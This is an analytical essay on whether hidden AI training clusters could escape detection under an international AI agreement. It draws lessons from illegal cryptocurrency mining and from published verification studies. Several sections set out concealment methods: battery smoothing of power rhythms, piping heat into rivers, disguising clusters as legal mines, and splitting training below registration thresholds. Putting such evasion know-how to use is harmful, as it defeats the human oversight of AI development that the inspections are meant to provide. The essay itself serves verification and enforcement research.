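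Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware in which a very fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. An inspector would have to get inside the server to use such a probe. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single chip themselves, its power draw of about 370 watts rose and fell rhythmically by only a few watts. They predict much larger swings in a large cluster, where the chips have to wait for each other.

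The method detects a regular rhythm, which can come from training, from inference on a large batch of documents, or from a chip's own power controls. An inspector would therefore have to investigate an alarm before calling it a violation.

More importantly for a search, the method works only if somebody has already found the building and put a fast meter on its supply. An inspector could use it to show that a declared data centre is training when its operator claims otherwise, but not to find which of a country's many warehouses contains AI chips. A utility could perhaps look for the rhythm with fast meters at its substations, but the training signal there would be mixed with the load of factories and homes, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't test the method under those conditions.

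### Power smoothing

Rapid power swings can cause problems for the electricity grid, so data-centre operators have a legitimate reason to smooth them out before they reach the meter. Batteries or other energy storage can do this by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they calculate. With perfect smoothing, the meter would record a flat load, much like a mining farm's.

The storage would not need to hold much energy. Suppose a 6-megawatt cluster takes one second per step, spends 70% of that time calculating, and uses 30% less power for the rest. The energy it must store is:

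1,800 kilowatts × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 second = 378 kilojoules

That is about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, roughly enough to boil a litre of water. The equipment would have to charge at more than a megawatt, though, and cycle 86,400 times a day. Kimpson and colleagues mention the cost of the electronics, the wear on the storage and the energy lost in each cycle, but don't estimate the total.

Partial smoothing is less of a problem for the inspector. In the simulations, halving the signal in a narrow band around the training rhythm reduced detection by at most two percentage points, but removing at least 90% of that signal sometimes cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

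An inspector could get around the smoothing by placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either placement requires the operator to let inspectors further into the site, and if the storage is inside the server racks, the meter must go there too.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would be hard to tell from power use what chips were doing if a government was trying to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues' results give reason to be more optimistic about sites that inspectors can enter. The earlier doubt still seems justified when the meter is outside the site and the government controls everything behind it.

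### Internet traffic

Internet providers could identify even one mining machine by its connection to a mining pool. AI training has no equivalent of the pool. The chips in an AI cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it travels over cables inside the site.

The operator could carry in the training data by hand. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on a few large hard drives. The finished model is much smaller, so the operator could carry it out the same way.

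A hidden cluster used for inference might need an outside connection to serve its users. But sending text to 1,000 people at 50 tokens a second each would take only about 1.6 megabits per second, and an encrypted connection would look like many others.

The traffic would be much heavier if the owner split training across several sites to keep each one small, because the sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. To send an update after every one-second step, a site would need 1.6 terabits per second. If the training method required an exchange only once every 500 steps, the average would fall to 3.2 gigabits per second.

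Even the lower rate is about ten million times the traffic that Recabarren and Carbunar recorded from mining machines. A provider could look for large, regular transfers among the same group of unexplained buildings, and finding one building might lead inspectors to the others. But ordinary data centres also send each other large backups, and a government could use private fibre-optic lines that no commercial provider monitors.

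Scher and Thiergart suggest using the difference in traffic to control known sites. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but limit the group's outside connection. The group could still send and receive text for inference, but it couldn't exchange training updates fast enough to take part efficiently in a larger run. This would stop declared chips from joining a secret training run, but it wouldn't help inspectors find undeclared chips.

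Splitting the cluster wouldn't necessarily remove the power rhythm. If the 5,000 chips at each site still worked in step and exchanged updates with other sites only occasionally, each site should keep its own rhythm.

### Heat and cooling

A kilowatt of AI chips produces as much heat as a kilowatt of mining machines, but in much less space. Smolaks puts the latest Nvidia racks at 130 kilowatts or more. One such rack uses as much power as two of the four Johor mining premises combined, and about 46 racks would make up a 6-megawatt cluster.

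Air can't easily carry that much heat away from one rack, so operators pump liquid to the chips. Water absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air. The average Johor farm, at 59 kilowatts, needed 3.3 cubic metres of air per second if the air warmed by 15 degrees. If it used water that warmed by the same amount, it would need slightly less than one litre per second.

Liquid cooling also gives the owner more choice about where the heat leaves. Most AI data centres send it to chillers or cooling towers on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI uses this equipment, along with backup generators and substations, to recognise data centres in satellite images. But some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

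An owner who wanted to hide the heat could pipe it away from the building, for example into a river. Six megawatts would warm a river carrying five cubic metres per second by only about 0.3 degrees. The pipes and pumps would themselves be evidence, but a thermal camera would show much less heat at the building than at a mining farm that blows hot air through its vents.

Noise also depends on the cooling. Air-cooled AI servers need powerful fans, so a hall full of them would probably give neighbours as much reason to complain as a mine does. Liquid cooling removes most of the fans next to the chips, which make a large part of the noise in an air-cooled hall. Pumps and outdoor chillers still make some noise, but the owner can put them away from neighbours.

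### From mining hall to AI hall

Companies that have moved from mining to AI show how different the two kinds of building need to be. According to Smolaks, many mines have no standard server racks, spare cooling equipment or backup generators, so they stop when the power fails. Some keep their machines outdoors with little more than a cover against the rain.

Applied Digital built a much more elaborate facility when it moved into AI at Ellendale, North Dakota. The design for the first 100-megawatt building included liquid cooling, two separate electricity feeds and 1.36 million litres of chilled water to keep the chips cool during a power cut. Racks could draw more than 300 kilowatts each. A secret cluster might not need such reliability, because its operator can save a training run's progress and resume after a power cut.

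Conversion can also be simpler, as IREN's campus in Childress, Texas, shows. Converge Digest describes 200 megawatts of custom-built, liquid-cooled halls for Microsoft, alongside a 60-megawatt project to refit existing halls with air-cooled AI chips. IREN (2026) expects the first of those air-cooled chips to come into use in early 2027. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 60 megawatts would power about 24,000 chips.

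Such a hall could look much the same from outside after its conversion, since it would use a similar amount of power and still expel its heat as warm air. A legal mine would therefore be a good disguise for a hidden AI cluster. It already has a large grid connection, and its constant load and fans would surprise nobody.

An inspector could test the disguise by comparing the mine's electricity use with its hash rate. At 19 joules per trillion guesses, the efficiency that bitbank gives for IREN's older machines, a 60-megawatt mine should produce about 3.2 exahashes per second. If the mining pool's records showed only 1.6, half the power might be going to something else. The owner could claim that the machines were old and inefficient, so the inspector would still need to look inside. The inspector could also use a fast power meter, because mining's power use lacks the rhythm of AI training.

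### People who know

A few people can run a mining farm, since the machines need little more than electricity and an internet connection. An AI cluster needs people who can connect thousands of chips, maintain their cooling and keep a training run going when parts fail. According to Smolaks, even companies that had run large mines for years had to hire engineers and consultants to design their AI data centres.

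Each of these people could report the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to checking an agreement. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them. An employee could tell inspectors about a site they have never heard of, whereas a meter or network monitor can't help until they know where to put it.

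Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The calculation used earlier for mining informants shows how much loyalty matters. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. If a government chose and watched its staff so carefully that each person's chance was only 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 39%.

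Staff may also not realise that they are breaking an agreement. A technician who installs cooling pipes in a government building has no reason to report it unless he knows that the government should have declared the chips inside. Interviews could help inspectors find contradictions between the accounts of people who each know only part of the project. Intelligence agencies could work without the host country's permission, but other countries may struggle to check their claims.

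### Purchases

An AI cluster probably leaves its clearest trail when its owner buys the chips, before anyone switches it on. At IREN's price of $46,000 per chip, 5,000 chips would cost $230 million. New mining machines for a 6-megawatt farm would cost about $10 million, and second-hand ones much less.

Purchases on that scale often involve several companies. IREN bought chips and equipment through Dell for its Microsoft contract, which included a 20% prepayment. It also leased 2,400 chips over 36 months for $102 million, so a finance company knew about them too. A private owner would find it hard to hide a similar purchase from everyone outside the company, but could lie about where the chips were going.

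A shortage of AI chips makes a large order more noticeable. TheEnergyMag's *IREN Shares Jump 16% as Bitcoin Mining Retreat Fuels AI Expansion* (2026) reports that IREN's executives told investors there were "virtually no idle GPUs", the type of chip most often used for AI. IREN sells AI computing, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. But if supply is that tight, a buyer who wants thousands of chips must compete with customers the manufacturers know well.

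Mining machines are much easier to buy discreetly than AI chips because resellers trade used ones across borders in large numbers. Smugglers can move AI chips too, and a government could divert chips from a declared data centre or make its own, without needing a bank loan. But it would have to keep the manufacturer's records consistent with what inspectors found at declared sites, whereas a miner with a few second-hand machines leaves almost no paperwork to check.

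### The clues compared

The last column compares an AI cluster with a mining farm that uses the same amount of power.

| Clue | Mining farm | AI cluster | Strength for an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or misused power | Common, because electricity is the main running cost | The owner can easily afford the bill | Probably absent |
| Flat load over days | Unusual in a house or shop | Similar during continuous training | About the same |
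| Power rhythm of about a second | None | A fast meter at a known site could detect it, unless smoothing removes it | Stronger, but not useful for a wide search |
| Internet traffic from one site | Regular messages to a mining pool | Training needs no outside connection | Absent or much weaker |
| Traffic between sites | None needed | Very heavy if training is spread out | Stronger, unless the lines are private |
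| Heat | Usually leaves as hot air through vents | The same amount, but water can carry it elsewhere | The same or weaker |
| Noise | Loud fans | Loud if air-cooled, quieter with liquid cooling | The same or weaker |
| Informants | A few people may be enough to run it | Needs specialist engineers and suppliers | Stronger, but less so in a loyal state programme |
| Purchases | Cheap machines with a large second-hand market | Scarce chips at $18,000 to $29,000 per kilowatt | Much stronger, unless a state makes or diverts the chips |

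## How large an AI cluster could stay hidden?

The answer depends on what an agreement forbids. Most proposals limit the computing used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its draft agreement would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Other proposals would ban runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

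### Mines beside the AI thresholds

The number of chips that a training run needs is:

chips = FLOP in the run / (FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a training run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' capacity, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 3,200 chips, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ needs about 160,000. The larger run is between seven and eight times the estimate Rahman cites for OpenAI's GPT-5.

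The table converts these numbers to power at 1 kilowatt per chip, without cooling, and to mining machines at 3.3 kilowatts each.

| Threshold or 90-day run | H100s | Power | Mining machines | Nearest mine in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's registration threshold | 16 | 16 kW | 5 | Tashkent region, 26 kW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.32 MW | 97 | Ingushetia, 0.3 MW, ran about three years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | 970 | Astana, up to 4.1 MW, ran about two years |
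| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | 160 MW | 48,000 | Fuzhou, 170 to 330 MW, ran about three years |

The farms in Ingushetia and Astana lasted for years with no reported help from officials, while the city's party chief protected the Fuzhou mine. The largest illicit find between those sizes was 33 megawatts of machines in the Urals, which may have come from several sites. The mining record includes private operators who hid enough power for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but none who hid enough for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without official protection.

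An operator with more time needs fewer chips. Rahman assumes a secret run could last up to two years. In that time, 400 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They would draw 0.4 megawatts, about as much as 120 mining machines. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unregistered would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own.

Newer chips also reduce the power a cluster needs for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's data centres in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, the cluster of 160,000 would need 70 megawatts and the cluster of 3,200 would need 1.4. A limit set in megawatts would therefore have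 to fall every year to cover the same amount of computing.

### What a satellite can pick out

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine the "breaking point" of each way of enforcing an agreement, meaning the size at which it stops working. They divide enforcement into controlling new chips, monitoring chips at known sites, and finding undeclared chips. They consider a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, mostly detectable if it isn't deliberately concealed. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

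The reasoning rests mainly on cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt cluster could fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A tower on a small building is therefore unusual but not proof of a cluster, since 3% of a million buildings is 30,000. An analyst also has to judge the size of the equipment. A 10-megawatt cluster would need tall rows of towers on the ground, while an ordinary building's tower is usually a small unit on the roof.

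At 1 megawatt, the cluster would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, it would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. A satellite could photograph the container, but an analyst would have no reason to pick it out.

The main test behind the 10-megawatt figure used an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, a program that detects data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

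The size below which the classifier fails could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, because the largest site it missed had 3.2 megawatts and the sample had none between those two sizes. The 6-megawatt sites that worried Scher and Thiergart fall in that range, as does the Samut Sakhon farm. Four small sites are also very few to judge by, since a classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would miss all four one time in 16.

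Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find, because intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten also considered only what is technically possible. They warn that legal and commercial obstacles, or a state's insistence on its sovereignty, might stop a search before technical limits do.

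Recognising a data centre in a satellite photograph is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and notes that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no obvious outward signs.

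The same study shows that the pictures are more useful once someone knows where to look. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations. Work at the site was first visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. An inspector who compared pictures of a whole region over time might notice such a site without an announcement, but he would see no construction if a cluster moved into an old factory.

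Researchers miss some data centres even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI uses news reports, permits and satellite pictures to map large American sites. It says that some are too obscure to appear in any of its initial sources, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. This doesn't contradict the 10-megawatt figure, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and doesn't examine every building. But it suggests that detectable sites will go undetected unless somebody pays for a much more thorough search.

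### False alarms and legal mines

Suppose an inspector has the electricity records of 10,000 sites with steady loads, one of which is a hidden AI cluster. A test that wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would produce about 100 false leads. Even if the test also flagged the cluster, it would be only one of about 101 flagged sites. The police could visit them all in a few weeks, but a foreign inspector who had to negotiate each visit might never finish.

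Ten thousand sites is a realistic number and may be low. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. The United States alone also has millions of mid-sized commercial customers that could draw as much power, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would add 10,000 wrong leads for each million of them. For data centres above 10 megawatts, the estimate is only 335 to 1,325, although it probably leaves out many in China. The same test would wrongly flag between 3 and 13 of those, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. This is another reason to expect detection to become difficult below 10 megawatts.

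A second, independent test would remove most of the wrong leads. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, the 100 would fall to one. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and satellite pictures as independent, but the two are only partly so, because a cold store has both a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment. If the second test also flagged half of the 100 wrong leads for this reason, the inspector would still have 50 to visit.

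Legal cryptocurrency mines are the hardest innocent sites to rule out when searching for a hidden AI cluster. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They average 75 megawatts each, enough for about 75,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the power needed for cooling, and the largest have up to 500 megawatts. A cluster of 160,000 chips would need 1.6% of the mines' combined capacity.

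Satellite images would not easily distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data centre. SatVu (2025) calls the Texas bitcoin mine in its thermal image a "flagship data centre", and an AI site would also have the cooling systems and substations visible in the image. Scher and Thiergart think satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They suggest that infrared images could at least show which buildings stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips and cooling run constantly. That would distinguish a data centre from an office, but not from a mine.

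With only 137 mines to inspect, a government that suspected them of hiding AI chips could send people into every one. The inspectors would need to look for rooms as well as buildings. Baker and colleagues propose inspections to check that declared data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. Ten percent of the power at an average American mine is 7.5 megawatts, more than twice what AI chips need for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

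### Counting the chips

Inspectors can also try to trace where all the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

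Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, since a million chips comparable to H100s would be enough for six clusters of 160,000. But those chips probably belong to a great many owners, and someone would have to gather them in one place without attracting attention.

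The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has described a possible deal between the United States and China, has a more optimistic estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records. If that rate applied to the 20.2 million, about 300,000 would still be missing. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in its model of covert projects and different intuitions within the team.

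Smuggling may already have hidden a similar amount of computing power. Epoch AI's tally of public allegations of diverted or missing chips comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But journalists and police probably miss most smuggling, so Epoch AI is almost certain that the real total is higher. The 98.5% therefore looks hard to achieve unless investigators could also recover smuggled chips from people with good reason to deny having them.

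The public often doesn't know where a chip is, even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or 3 million. If all of those are among the 15.7 million with known owners, nearly 13 million chips have a known owner but no known site. Under an agreement, a government could order each company to show inspectors its chips. A company that reported 5,000 of them broken or sold would then have to show inspectors the broken chips or name the buyer.

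This kind of accounting should get easier with time. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a registered site, only chips sold before the agreement could be missing. Those would wear out and fall behind newer models, but better training methods would let their owners do more with each one, so they would stay useful for longer than their age suggests.

### What the surviving gigawatts imply

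Iran and China each seem to have failed to find mines that together used far more power than a large training run needs. Tavanir's estimate of 2,000 megawatts of illegal mining in Iran is more than twelve times the 160 megawatts in the table. The hash-rate map gives a much lower estimate of 9 exahashes per second, but even mining at that rate would have taken 270 to 900 megawatts. China's hidden mines probably used 2,900 megawatts or more in October 2025.

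Hidden mining farms are weak evidence that either country could overlook a 160-megawatt AI cluster. The farms that Iran found averaged 29 machines, or about 95 kilowatts. If the undiscovered farms are similar, 2,000 megawatts of hidden mining is spread across about 21,000 small sites, each of which only had to go unnoticed on its own street. A training cluster usually has all its chips in one place so that they can exchange data quickly, so a 160-megawatt cluster would probably be a single site about 1,700 times as large as the average farm Iran found.

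Suppose an operator instead copied the miners and split 160 megawatts of AI chips among 1,700 sites of 95 kilowatts each. Tavanir's figures imply that searchers find about 3.6% of machines a year, or 0.9% in 90 days. If the same rate applied to these sites, searchers would find about 15 of them during a 90-day run. The chance of finding none would be less than one in a million.

A miner can accept such losses, because his other farms earn just as much as before and usually hold no evidence against one another. An AI network might also keep training without 15 of its sites. But a raid would give inspectors undeclared chips, and perhaps an internet connection that led to the other 1,685 sites. The operator would have to hope that the police mistook the chips for a small private business.

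The 3.6% rate might be too high for AI sites, because their owners would pay for their electricity. It might also be too low, because a government that feared a secret AI project would presumably search harder than Iran has searched for miners. Even at a tenth of that rate, the operator would expect to lose one or two sites.

China's surviving mines are harder to interpret because no reliable public record shows their size. Some operators in Xinjiang advertised their sites on social media, which suggests they didn't expect the authorities to act. If local officials tolerated large mines, the gigawatts of mining that survived in China reflect how willing officials were to enforce the ban more than how well they could find mines.

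### Could training spread out as mining does?

Mining is easy to spread across sites because the machines work independently. AI researchers have been trying to make training easier to spread out too. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods reduce the data passing between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more. An ordinary internet connection could then be enough to link the sites.

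Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether a developer could get around MIRI's proposal. In the simulations, every site stays within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the sites communicate over internet connections like those in homes. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a medium-sized company could afford. Spreading the larger run across sites makes it about three times as expensive as doing it in one place, but Rahman doesn't consider that a serious obstacle.

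The hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much as the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP. Much of that computing would be wasted, because the small sites limit the size of the model and the copies of the model diverge. Rahman calculates that the resulting model would be about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

There are good reasons to think the cost will fall. Rahman says that where he had to extrapolate beyond published experiments, he usually assumed worse performance than he expected. Google and others are still improving the methods for commercial reasons, and some new versions can keep running when part of the hardware fails. The simulator originally compressed the data sent between sites by a factor of 16, but a later experiment achieved a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. The cost would also increase much less if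 the sites were larger, so an agreement that registered only clusters of 1,000 chips or more would be much easier to evade.

These simulations, however, leave out difficulties that would mostly make evasion harder. Someone has to rent hundreds of sites, install expensive chips and repair the ones that fail. Baker and colleagues point out that a very decentralised network would probably need many accomplices. If only two people knew about each of 1,700 sites, and each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, inspectors could expect 17 reports a year.

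Rahman says that inspectors could not detect sites below the monitoring threshold from their heat or electricity use, and would have to rely on internet traffic and visits. The mining record suggests that this is too pessimistic for homes. Sixteen H100s would draw about three times the peak load of the example home in the section on electricity records, and Iranian inspectors used to detect single mining machines from much smaller increases. Rahman is probably right about factories and office blocks. Internet traffic would also help less than it did with miners, because AI training has no equivalent of public mining pools.

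He recommends countermeasures that do not depend on recognising a building from outside, such as tracking chips, investigating purchases and encouraging whistleblowers. Another is to set the registration threshold by memory as well as computing power, since memory limits the size of the model that a small site can train.

### Under water and under ground

A state might prefer to keep its chips together and hide them from satellites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine an exotic way to do this, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They conclude that only a well-resourced state could manage it, at great cost, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

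Power and cooling would not be the main problems. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which is well within the capacity of existing submarine cables, and cold seawater would carry away the heat. Underwater computing has only been tried on a much smaller scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. That capsule drew 240 kilowatts and contained none of the chips used to train AI.

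Maintenance would be the main problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs require unplugging and cleaning a connector by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would need many spare chips and connections, or would have to keep lifting capsules to the surface.

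Outsiders would have trouble noticing the cluster once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most coastal waters the current would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its normal variation. In a calm lake or inlet, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which a satellite might detect. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, and an underwater microphone could pick this up from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the microphone would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

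Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These ships carry transponders that report their position. The capsules would have to come from shipyards that can make large pressure vessels, which are found mainly in the 14 to 17 countries able to build full-sized submarines. Satellites can monitor both the ships and the yards, but that would not help if the state finished the work before monitoring began.

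Teague and colleagues therefore think a state could hide a cluster much more easily underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the chips in either, and an industrial building would need very little suspicious construction. Scher and Thiergart mention that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but only from near the site. Investigators can use them to help confirm a suspicion about one mine or tunnel, but not to search a whole country for others.

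### Who is hiding the cluster?

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain. Rahman says more confidently that data centres on the scale of the largest AI projects can't be hidden because they use too much power and space. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify who is hiding the site.

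A private company has to hide from its own government, as miners do. Mines of up to about 6 megawatts have survived for a year or more while stealing their power, and an AI company that paid its bills would be harder for the utility to notice. A private cluster of a few thousand chips in an industrial building therefore seems possible, if the company could get the chips without leaving a record. Rahman's claim is convincing for a cluster ten times that size, because the company would have to explain a very large grid connection and a purchase of more than a billion dollars.

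A state hiding its own project controls most of the evidence. It can refuse permission for surveillance flights, which would leave foreign inspectors with little more than satellites, spies and the chip manufacturers' records. Military projects are especially hard to see, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that military AI use leaves "essentially no public trace". Its estimate includes 45,000 H100-equivalents for China's government surveillance, military-related and industrial AI combined, but its author has less confidence in that number than in any other part of the estimate. It is reasonable to worry that a large and determined state could hide a cluster at the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, and the unexplained chips would be enough to build one that size.

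A state may also shelter a cluster that someone else owns, as Fuzhou's party chief did with a mining company. Such a state can obstruct inspectors as well as one running its own project, but it has less control over the owner's suppliers and engineers, many of whom may be foreign. Other governments could question them, demand the owner's accounts or stop further chip deliveries without entering the country hosting the cluster.
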